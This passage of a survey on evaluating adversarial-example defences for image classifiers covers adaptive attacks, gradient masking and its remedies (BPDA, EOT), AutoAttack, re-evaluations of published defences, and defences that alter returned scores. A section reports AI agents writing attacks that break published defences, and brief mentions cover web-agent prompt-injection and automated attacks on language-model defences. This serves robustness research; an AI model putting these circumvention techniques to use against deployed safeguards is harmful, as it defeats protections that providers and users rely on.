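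Their third recommendation is to include hard settings: targeted attacks, small budgets and adversarially trained models. Almost every attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time against an ordinary model with a large budget, so it is hard to tell which attacks are stronger. When they halved the ℓ∞ budget from 16/255 to 8/255, some success rates fell below 60%. Against an adversarially trained model, the best and worst attacks were as much as 30 points apart. The ranking can also change between hard settings. SMIMI-FGSM did well in most of them, but VMI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM beat it against another robust model.

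### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it tests. Carlini and colleagues consider it the most important part of any evaluation. They start from Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if everything about its design except the key is public. Existing attacks were tuned against earlier defences, so their failure against a new defence may mean only that they need adjusting.

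The defender may keep some things secret, provided they are easy to replace and an attacker can't work them out from queries. Fresh random noise for every query can qualify. A fixed list of numbers added to every output does not, because an attacker who knows what an output would have been without the list can recover it by subtraction.

An adaptive attack does not require white-box access. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows a defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but has no access to its weights or gradients. A black-box attacker can adapt in the same way after reading a published description of the defence.

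Measured robustness can depend heavily on whether the attacker knows about the defence. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, an agent whose images passed through JPEG compression was 40.0% accurate against an attacker who didn't know about the compression and 8.3% accurate against one who did. The test used only 60 inputs, but the confidence intervals (28.3% to 51.7% and 1.7% to 16.7%) don't overlap.

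By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, although almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks. The designers of twelve defences confirmed the results. The original tests usually missed the weaknesses because their attacks pursued the wrong objective or were borrowed from an earlier paper about a different defence.

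One of the thirteen defenses looked so sound that Tramèr and colleagues expected it to withstand attack. It combined a CIFAR-10 classifier with ten adversarially trained detectors, one per class. If the classifier predicted "cat", for example, the cat detector scored the image, and the system rejected it when the score was too low.

The designers had tested the defense with an adaptive attack that first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong classes. But only the detector for the predicted class can reject the image, so raising the "truck" score when the classifier predicts "cat" wastes the attack's perturbation budget.

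Tramèr and colleagues instead pushed the classifier towards one wrong class and then raised the score of that class's detector. They repeated this for all nine wrong classes and kept the best result. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy fell from the reported 30% to 11%. The robust accuracy of a second version, which used only the detectors, fell from 55% to 37%, below what ordinary adversarial training achieves.

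They also explain that passing a standard set of attacks is weak evidence of robustness, because for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They recommend using older attacks as a sanity check and basing the main evaluation on attacks aimed at the new defence's weakest parts.

### Can an evaluation ever be complete?

One objection is that this standard is impossible to meet, because a defence is robust only if no attack works, and no evaluator can try every attack. Carlini and colleagues accept the premise and call robustness a "negative goal". Without a certificate, some doubt about a defence's robustness always remains.

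An evaluator can have good reasons to stop attacking a defence before its accuracy reaches 0%. Tramèr and colleagues gave several for stopping with the ten-detector defence. The defence was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are misleading to the attacker. Its detectors behaved like those of other robust models, and the attack was simple enough that a hidden mistake was unlikely. Doubling the number of steps to 200 and starting from ten random points lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

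These reasons make a much stronger attack unlikely, but they depend on judgement, and the same researchers had initially expected this defence to resist their attacks. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask designers to state precisely what their defence should withstand and to release its code and trained model, so that others can keep trying to break it. Releasing the code and model saves a lot of work, as the researchers who re-examined a group of 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. In 2019, only about one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

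### AI agents that attack published defences

Automation could reduce that backlog, but Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could evaluate a defence comprehensively. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and it only partly succeeded against two that their hand-designed attacks broke completely.

In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) divided known adaptive attacks into reusable parts and had a program search for the best combination for each defence. On 10 of 24 defended models, the resulting attacks produced 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14, they did about as well or slightly better.

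AI agents can also read a defence's code and write an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents do this on 75 image defences, of which 51 are implementations from research papers and 24 are simplified versions from an online course. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and may change each image by an ℓ∞ distance of at most 8/255, or 0.3 for MNIST. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

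The first results, from March 2025, showed a large gap between exercises and real research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the real ones. The best model on real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of 51. Its attempts had four stages, and most failures came early:

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence as a function from image to scores | 31 |
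| Make that function usable for computing gradients | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step gradient attack | 13 |
| Carry out a many-step gradient attack | 11 |

Many of these failures were due more to software problems than to the robustness of the defences. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't contain. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

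By the time the paper appeared at a conference in July 2025, the results had improved. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and an ensemble of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the course defences (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). AI agents have become much more capable since then, so these figures probably understate what they can do now.

The other 63% are not necessarily robust. A defence counts as unbroken even if its accuracy falls from 90% to 46%, and an agent's failure, like any failed attack, gives only an upper bound on robustness. A successful attack also doesn't always refute the original paper, because some of the implementations were simplified or used poor settings.

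More recent work uses agents to invent general attack methods instead of attacking one defence at a time. In *Claudini* (2026), a paper on language models, agents started with more than 30 published attacks and developed new ones that outperformed them all, mostly by recombining and tuning existing parts. The paper proposes such automated search as the minimum standard for testing any defence.

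## Gradient masking

An attack that follows a model's gradients can fail because the model has no adversarial examples within the budget, or because the gradients don't lead to the ones it has. The second case is called gradient masking. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, call it one of the most common reasons a defence looks effective until someone breaks it.

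The decision boundary of a robust model is more than ε away from the image. When a model's gradients are masked, the boundary can be well within ε, but the gradient at the image is zero, random or wrong.

### A one-pixel example

Suppose a model takes an image with a single grey pixel, rounds the pixel value x to the nearest 0.1, and has the margin

0.55 − round(x)

The class changes at x = 0.55, where the rounded value jumps from 0.5 to 0.6. An image value of 0.54 rounds to 0.5, so the margin is 0.05 and the label is correct. Every value between 0.45 and 0.55 gives the same margin, so the gradient at 0.54 is exactly zero.

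The sign of zero is zero, so a gradient attack never moves the image. With a budget of ε = 0.06, an evaluator would record this image as robust however many steps the attack takes. Yet any increase of more than 0.01 makes the label wrong. Adding 0.06, for example, gives 0.60, where the margin is −0.05.

Without the rounding, the margin would be 0.55 − x, its gradient would be −1, and the first step of the same attack would succeed. The boundary is at 0.55 in both models, so the rounding adds no robustness.

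### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by a defence's design rather than learned by the model in training. It describes three kinds and a way to overcome each.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect. They can result from numerical error or from a step without a useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression. The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the complete defence as usual, but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Many defences process the image with a function that changes it only slightly, so the attacker can often compute the gradient as if the function returned its input unchanged. In the one-pixel model, this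 means treating round(x) as x. The gradient becomes −1, and one step of 0.06 raises the pixel to 0.60 and changes the label.

The approximate gradients are slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. The attacker uses the approximation only to compute gradients and still runs the image through the real defence. Running the image through the approximation as well made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

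Thermometer encoding is a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and 80% when the encoding was combined with adversarial training. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone does better than 30%, so adding the encoding made the model less robust.

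**Stochastic gradients** depend on random choices that the defence makes each time it runs, such as how to resize the image. A gradient from one run may not apply to the next. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), in which the attacker computes the gradient many times at the same image and follows the average. This works because the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients:

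∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

Here t is the random transformation and E is the average over its possible values. If the true slope for one pixel is 1 and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5, a single run gives the wrong sign 42% of the time. Averaging 25 runs reduces this to 16%, and averaging 100 runs reduces it to 2%.

One such defence randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs. Its designers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they considered an attack over many more random patterns computationally impossible. Expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced accuracy to 0%.

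**Vanishing and exploding gradients** arise when a defence passes the image through a network many times, feeding each output into the next round. The overall gradient is roughly the product of the slopes of all the rounds. After 100 rounds, a slope of 0.5 per round gives a gradient of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, which is too small for an attack to use, and a slope of 1.5 gives about 4 × 10¹⁷, which is too large.

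Reparameterization gives the attacker a usable gradient. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z) and searches over z, choosing h so that the defence g leaves its outputs unchanged, i.e. g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker can then skip the loop that computes g and use the gradient of f(h(z)), where f is the classifier. For example, Defense-GAN replaces each digit with a similar image from a generator, a network that produces pictures of digits. An attacker can search among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would not alter.

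### Seven of nine defences

Athalye and colleagues tested these remedies on nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine argued for white-box robustness without offering a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients:

| Defence | Dataset | Kind of gradient | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 0% |
| Image transformations, such as JPEG | ImageNet | shattered | 0% |
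| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none of these | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none of these | 15% |

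The budgets differ, so the defences cannot be ranked by comparing rows. Where a paper combined its defence with adversarial training, the table gives the result for the defence alone.

Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven defences that had obfuscated gradients. The seventh, Defense-GAN, held out partly because it worked imperfectly. It altered even its own generator's images, which spoiled the reparameterized attack, and BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time. One of the seven, local intrinsic dimensionality, was designed to detect adversarial examples, not to serve as a full defence. The two methods without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower their claimed accuracy.

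### Warning signs

The same paper lists five signs that an attack is failing because of the gradients:

- **A one-step attack beats a many-step attack.** Many small steps should do at least as well as one large step. If they do worse, the search has probably become stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.** An attacker with full access can always ignore the parameters and run the black-box attack. With thermometer encoding, adversarial examples from another model cut accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack had left 80%.
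- **An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.** With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should always succeed.
- **Random sampling succeeds where a gradient attack fails.** If 100,000 random points within the budget include an adversarial example, a working gradient attack should have found one too.
- **A larger ε does not increase success.** As noted in the previous section, a larger budget can only help the attacker.

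Random sampling would quickly expose the one-pixel model, because 42% of the values within the budget (0.48 to 0.60) are above 0.55.

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, adds another sign of gradient masking, a large gap between a model's accuracy under one-step attacks and its accuracy under stronger ones. One test used a CIFAR-10 network trained on one-step adversarial examples with a budget of 16/255. Its accuracy rose from 71% on unaltered images to 88.5% under the one-step attack, but fell to 0% under a 25-step attack. The first sign on the list would not catch this model, because the 25-step attack was more effective than the one-step attack, as it should be.

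### Passing the checklist is not proof

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of five signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents Parametric Noise Injection as a counterexample. This defence, which adds random noise inside the network and learns how much to add, shows none of the five signs.

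They tested it on adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks with 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives accuracy under a ten-step gradient attack for one version of the defence:

| Model and attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 65.4% | 50.9% |
| Noise, ordinary gradient | 70.3% | 60.6% |
| Noise, gradient averaged over 25 runs | 62.7% | 44.5% |

At the larger budget, the noise seemed to add almost 10 points of robust accuracy, but under expectation over transformation (EOT) the noisy model scored about 6 points lower than the model without noise. All the noisy versions tested, including some on a vision transformer, scored below their baselines under the ten-step attack with EOT.

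The checklist probably misses the noise because the noise weakens the gradient without destroying it. More steps and larger budgets still help the attacker, and the noise also hinders black-box attacks. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist but concede that even this may miss some cases.

*MemLoss* (2025), a paper on adversarial training, uses similar reasoning. It takes the small effect of extra attack steps and restarts as a sign that its model is free of gradient obfuscation, but extra steps would have no effect at all on the one-pixel model. The paper's test with AutoAttack, a set of varied attacks described below, is better evidence.

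### Measuring masking by degree

The warning signs are either present or absent, but a model's gradients can be partly useful, so Gomes looked for a graded measure. One of the two best was the cosine similarity between the perturbations from a one-step attack and a ten-step attack. A value near 1 means that the first gradient already pointed in roughly the direction the ten-step attack ended up taking. The other compares successive steps of the same attack to measure how often it changes direction.

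| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-step adversarial training, 8/255 | 35.0% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 39.0% | 0.48 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 39.0% | 0.45 |
| Gradient clipping during training | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.12 |
| One-step adversarial training, 16/255 | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| No defence | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 |

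All the attacks had a perturbation budget of 8/255. Two published defences, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, fall between the clearly masked models and the sound ones, which supports the idea that masking is a matter of degree.

The ordinary network in the last row scores as low as the worst masked one, although a many-step gradient attack breaks it easily. A low value therefore suggests masking only if the model also appears robust to some attacks. Gomes adds that the values depend on the architecture, so an evaluator first needs a reference value from a robust model of the same type.

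### AutoAttack

Many of these problems come from relying on a single attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning for each new defence. They were responding to two weaknesses of projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual many-step attack: its fixed step size and its loss function.

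PGD usually maximizes cross-entropy, the loss used in ordinary training. The gradient of this loss with respect to the raw class scores is p − y, where p is the model's class probabilities and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. If the correct class's raw score is far enough above the others, the computer rounds p to exactly y, so the gradient is zero and the attack stops. A developer can cause this by multiplying the raw scores by a large number, which leaves every predicted label unchanged and adds no robustness.

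Croce and Hein therefore introduced the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" are the raw scores:

DLR = −(z_correct − z_other) / (z_1 − z_3)

Here z_other is the highest raw score of any wrong class, and z_1 and z_3 are the highest and third-highest raw scores overall. For raw scores of 3, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, DLR is −2/3. Multiplying these scores by 100 leaves DLR unchanged, whereas cross-entropy would then have a gradient of zero.

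AutoAttack's four parts are:

1. APGD with cross-entropy. APGD is a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress slows, each time returning to the best image found so far.
2. APGD with a targeted form of DLR, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label instead of searching within a fixed budget.
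4. Square Attack, the random search described earlier, with 5,000 queries.

An image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks, which are two versions of APGD, FAB and Square Attack. Square Attack is included because it uses no gradients, so it can succeed where gradient masking stops the other three. For one CIFAR-10 defence, the designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. The two versions of APGD reduced accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%, while FAB had no effect, leaving it at 79.3%. Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%, and all four together reduced it to 18.5%.

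Conversely, APGD with the DLR loss can find adversarial examples that APGD with cross-entropy misses. Another CIFAR-10 defence kept 79.7% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but only 41.2% with DLR.

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one model, where the difference was 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

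### Masking that nobody designed

Ordinary training can also produce masked gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is easy, and the networks became extremely confident. In attacks on a small convolutional network and a ResNet-20, the first gradient was exactly zero for all 500 filled bubbles tested. For some models, the attack failed on part of the images even with an unlimited budget.

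The cause was rounding in the computer's arithmetic. The smallest positive number that the standard 32-bit format can store is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. With two classes, the lower returned score falls below this once the raw scores differ by about 103, and the computer rounds it to zero. Mahmood and colleagues solved the problem with a two-class version of DLR, since the original formula needs a third score.

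They believed that all earlier cases of masking came from defences against adversarial examples, but Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, had already found it in models trained to protect privacy. Differentially private training limits each training example's influence on the model by capping its contribution to an update at a chosen size C and adding random noise, whose strength depends on a second setting, σ.

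Tursynbek and colleagues had earlier reported that some of these settings seemed to make MNIST models more robust. Boenisch and colleagues reproduced the effect. With C = 10 and σ = 2 or 3, the success rate of PGD on one network levelled off after about ten steps and never reached 100%. But when they ran the label-only Boundary Attack, the private model proved far less robust than the same network without private training. With an ℓ2 budget of 1 and σ = 2, the attack succeeded on 98.3% of images for the private model, compared with 19.1% for the non-private one.

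PGD failed because of the model's gradients. More of them were zero than in the ordinary model, and others were very large, reaching about ±200 instead of ±10. A second network showed no plateau under the same settings, so the effect also depends on the architecture.

Boenisch and colleagues then chose settings that made the masking worse. PGD stalled on the resulting models, and the Boundary Attack matched or outperformed it. An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fooled the models on every image, so an evaluator who checked only whether unlimited attacks fail would have missed the masking.

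### When black-box attacks miss masking too

Black-box attacks do not need the model's gradients, but they need informative outputs. In the one-pixel model, an attacker who estimates the gradient by querying 0.5401 and 0.5399 gets the same margin twice and concludes that the slope is zero. Square Attack does better because it tries the full budget at once, moving to either 0.48 or 0.60. On a photograph, though, an attacker using random search cannot tell good changes from bad ones if the model returns exactly 1.0 for the correct class over a wide region. Some defences deliberately cause this by altering the returned scores, but flat scores do not affect label-only attacks, which do not use them.

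A black-box attack can reveal gradient masking and still overestimate a model's robustness. On one model in Croce and Hein's study, accuracy was 89.5% under APGD with cross-entropy and 35.8% under Square Attack. The gap is a clear warning sign of masking, but 35.8% is also too high, because APGD with the DLR loss reduced accuracy to 0%.

Randomness causes larger errors. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only the denoiser, for at most one pass through the data. Every part of the combined model was differentiable, yet gradient attacks mostly failed. Boytsov and colleagues then grouped three such models and had one of them, picked at random, answer each query. These are the accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255:

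| Model | No attack | PGD, 50 steps | Square Attack | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with a denoiser | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice among three | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

Square Attack exposes gradient masking in the single model but not in the group. It keeps a change to the image if the score improves, but with the group, the score also changes when a different model processes the query. BPDA works on both because the denoiser barely changes the image, so the attacker can leave the denoiser out when computing the gradient.

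A group of three models, each with a denoiser in front of an adversarially trained classifier, kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack's attacks, but adversarial examples computed without the denoiser reduced it to 18.2%. The combination of masking and randomness seems to defeat AutoAttack, which worked well against random groups of varied models without denoisers. AutoAttack's standard version for randomized models contains only gradient attacks, which makes the masking harder to notice, so Boytsov and colleagues had to add Square Attack themselves.

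A black-box attack with too few queries can also fail to reveal gradient masking. Gomes compared PGD with SPSA, which estimates gradients from random perturbations much as NES does, using 256 samples in each of 15 steps. Feature Scatter's accuracy was 67.5% under PGD and 67.0% under SPSA, so comparing the two would have given little sign of masking, but AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39.0%. Boytsov and colleagues found a similar gap on an ImageNet transformer with no defence. Its accuracy was 60% after ten steps with estimated gradients, but 0% under PGD with true gradients.

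### Re-evaluations since 2024

"Ensemble everything everywhere" is a 2024 defence that classifies an image from several noisy copies at different resolutions. It also makes predictions at several layers of the network and merges them with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax adjusts the layers' scores so that no single layer or class dominates, then takes the third-highest score for each class.

The defence had passed AutoAttack. Attacks on it also produced changes that people could recognize, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat", and earlier researchers had seen this in robust models. Zhang and colleagues trained it with the designers' code and added improvements to the attack one at a time. The table gives accuracy on 100 images per dataset with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

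| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from this attack and a similar one using APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

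Removing CrossMax while computing the perturbation caused the largest drop on CIFAR-10, so CrossMax had been masking gradients. None of the techniques was new. The designers reported somewhat higher robustness for larger models, which Zhang and colleagues could not test because the designers did not release them.

An existing check would also have shown that the evaluation was weak. The evaluator retrains the model's last layer so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. For this defence, the attack found only 60% of those examples.

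The first version of the re-evaluation had a bug. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured ε from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the final perturbations were up to ten times too large. One of the defence's designers found the bug. The figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images to disk and check them with a separate program.

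Diffusion purifiers have been re-evaluated repeatedly. These defences add noise to an image and then remove it with a diffusion model, which is meant to remove the attacker's perturbation too. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against them to vanishing or exploding gradients, heavy memory use and randomness. Many evaluators approximated the gradient to save memory. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) instead computed the exact gradient and averaged it over repeated random runs (EOT). Accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 70.64% to 55.96% for the purifier DiffPure, and from a claimed 90.10% to 40.97% for another, GDMP.

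BPDA is less useful against diffusion purifiers than against JPEG compression. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), these purifiers noticeably change even unaltered images, so an attacker can't treat their output as equal to their input.

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that EOT also has limits, because averaging over all the random runs can produce an ineffective gradient. If brightening a pixel would fool half the runs and darkening it would fool the other half, the average gradient is close to zero. The paper's attack concentrates on the vulnerable runs instead.

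Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, attribute the apparent robustness of diffusion purification to inaccurate gradients and a flaw in how evaluators count successes. Most tests purify each adversarial example once, but a real attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If an image fools the defence 20% of the time, ten submissions give a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance of at least one success. *DiffBreak* reports that the defence's robustness collapses once the evaluation allows repeated submissions.

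*TARO* (2026) reports that a version of DiffPure had 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under DiffBreak's low-frequency attack, which makes broad, smooth changes to the image. The attack limits perceptual difference instead of a norm, so the result doesn't refute claims about ℓ∞ budgets. The paper also proposes a purifier that kept 90.1% accuracy under this attack, which is an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

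Some defences hold up when tested for gradient masking. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested purifiers that compress an image and reconstruct it. One, Hyperprior, did well when attackers used its own gradients but collapsed under black-box attacks and BPDA. Others, designed to produce more realistic reconstructions, lost little accuracy under the same adaptive attacks.

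## Defences that alter the returned scores

A provider can make the returned scores less useful to an attacker without changing its classifier. A score-based attack keeps a change to the image if the margin falls, so it can keep the wrong changes when the reported margin is noisy or moves in the wrong direction. The first defences of this kind added random noise. Several newer ones apply a fixed rule that changes the scores but keeps the predicted label.

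### Random noise

Byun, Go and Kim (2021) observed in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that adding a little noise to each input disrupts most query attacks and barely affects accuracy. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) analysed the same idea in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. Their Random Noise Defense (RND) adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν to the image at every query and returns the scores for the noisy image.

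RND works best when its noise is large compared with the attacker's test changes to the image. If NES shifts pixel values by about 0.001 and the noise shifts them by about 0.02, most of the difference between two returned scores comes from the noise. The attacker can respond by making larger test changes. When the test changes and the noise were both 0.01, NES succeeded on almost all CIFAR-10 images.

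The attacker can also repeat each query and average the scores. Qin and colleagues tested this with ν = 0.02 and a total limit of 10,000 queries. Ten repeats raised Square Attack's success rate from 69.9% to 87.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.7% to 82.9% on ImageNet. The mean number of queries in its successful ImageNet attacks rose from 93 to 328. For NES on ImageNet, averaging lowered the success rate from 23.8% to 21.9%, probably because the repeats left it with fewer steps. With ten times the query budget, NES reached 30.9%, but its successful attacks then took 7,582 queries on average instead of 2,532.

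When Qin and colleagues tuned the test changes and the number of repeats, RND stopped Square Attack on only 11.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 10.1% of ImageNet images. It also lowered ordinary accuracy from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet. Noise was more useful when combined with adversarial training, where it raised the share of CIFAR-10 images that withstood Square Attack from 49.9% to 73.0%.

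Later defences put the randomness elsewhere. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add it to the network's hidden layers. Boundary Defense adds it to the raw class scores. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply all the raw scores by one random number, for example between 0.5 and 10, which keeps the classes in the same order, so the predicted label never changes.

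Dashtbani and colleagues compared the four approaches on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Square Attack had 1,000 steps per image and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, so ten queries per step could use up to 10,000 queries:

| Where the randomness enters | Accuracy lost | Attack success, 1 query per step | 5 queries | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (RND, ν = 0.02) | 3.4 points | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% |
| Hidden layers | 0.6 points | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% |
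| Raw scores, added noise | 0.4 points | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% |
| Raw scores, random scaling | none | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% |

Of the defences compared above, random scaling holds up best against averaging, but averaging is not the best attack on it. The DLR loss from the previous section divides one gap between raw scores by another, so multiplying every raw score by the same factor leaves it unchanged. An attacker who sees every score could try to lower that ratio instead of the margin, using one query per step, as long as the scaled scores do not round to 0 or 1. The comparison does not include such an attack.

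*PuriDefense* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses small networks, called purifiers, that try to remove the attacker's perturbation. The defence divides the image into patches and picks a purifier at random for each patch, which takes about as much computation as running one purifier on the whole image. The random choice matters because an attacker can search for an image that fools both a fixed purifier and the model behind it. With a single fixed purifier, robust accuracy on ImageNet was only 5.1% under strong attacks.

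### Reversing the margin

Averaging is useless against a defence that always gives the same answer to the same image. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed such a defence, known as AAA. It divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the margin within each one. In its simplest version, AAA-linear, a true margin M becomes

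reported margin = 2τ·⌊M/τ⌋ + τ − M

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. These margins are differences between raw scores, so they can exceed 1. With τ = 4, a true margin of 3 gives a reported margin of 4 − 3 = 1, and a true margin of 2 gives 4 − 2 = 2. The attacker has made progress but sees the margin rise from 1 to 2, and therefore rejects the change.

AAA then adjusts the raw scores to match two targets, the false margin and a realistic confidence for the top class. After 2,500 queries of Square Attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 80.6% with AAA-linear, 67.4% with adversarial training, 49.2% with RND and 0.1% with no defence. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall.

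An attacker who knows about AAA-linear can look for changes that raise the reported margin. In Chen and colleagues' own test, this reduced accuracy after 100 queries from 81.4% to 57.3%. They therefore offered a second version, AAA-sine, in which the reported margin follows a wave:

| True margin (τ = 4) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by AAA-sine | 4.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 |

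An attack that only minimises gets stuck near a true margin of 3, and one that only maximises gets stuck near 1. In the same test, accuracy stayed above 76% whether the attacker minimised or maximised.

The table also shows how an attacker can get around the defence by minimising until the search stalls, then maximising, then minimising again. *Dashed Line Defense*, presented at AISTATS in 2026, tested this tactic on 1,000 ImageNet images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The attack switched direction after 23 steps without progress. RegNet-Y with AAA-sine had an accuracy of 61.7% under the ordinary Square Attack and 41.5% under this version. Dashtbani and colleagues call a similar tactic the Pendulum attack. On CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate against AAA-sine from 45.8% to 81.4%, but successful attacks took an average of 2,946 queries instead of 115.

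### A mapping with gaps

Dashed Line Defense (DLD) tries to mislead attackers in both directions at once. Each interval of length τ has two lines. If the true margin is u above the bottom of its interval, the reported margin is one of these two amounts above the bottom:

upper line: hτ + (1 − h)·u

lower line: hτ − h·u

Here h is a setting between 0 and 1. The defence cuts the interval into narrow stripes, and the mapping alternates between the two lines from one stripe to the next. With τ = 4 and h = 0.3, a true margin of 3 becomes either 3.3 or 0.3. A minimising attacker who lands on 0.3 is trapped, because every smaller true margin in that interval produces a larger reported one. A maximising attacker gets trapped on the upper line in the same way.

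The paper tried four versions of Square Attack. One of them accepts half of all changes that look worse. Another uses simulated annealing, which accepts such changes often at first and more rarely later. These are the accuracies for RegNet-Y:

| Attack | No defence | RND, ν = 0.02 | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.1% | 53.8% | 79.9% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
| Reversing direction | 6.9% | 58.2% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 77.7% |
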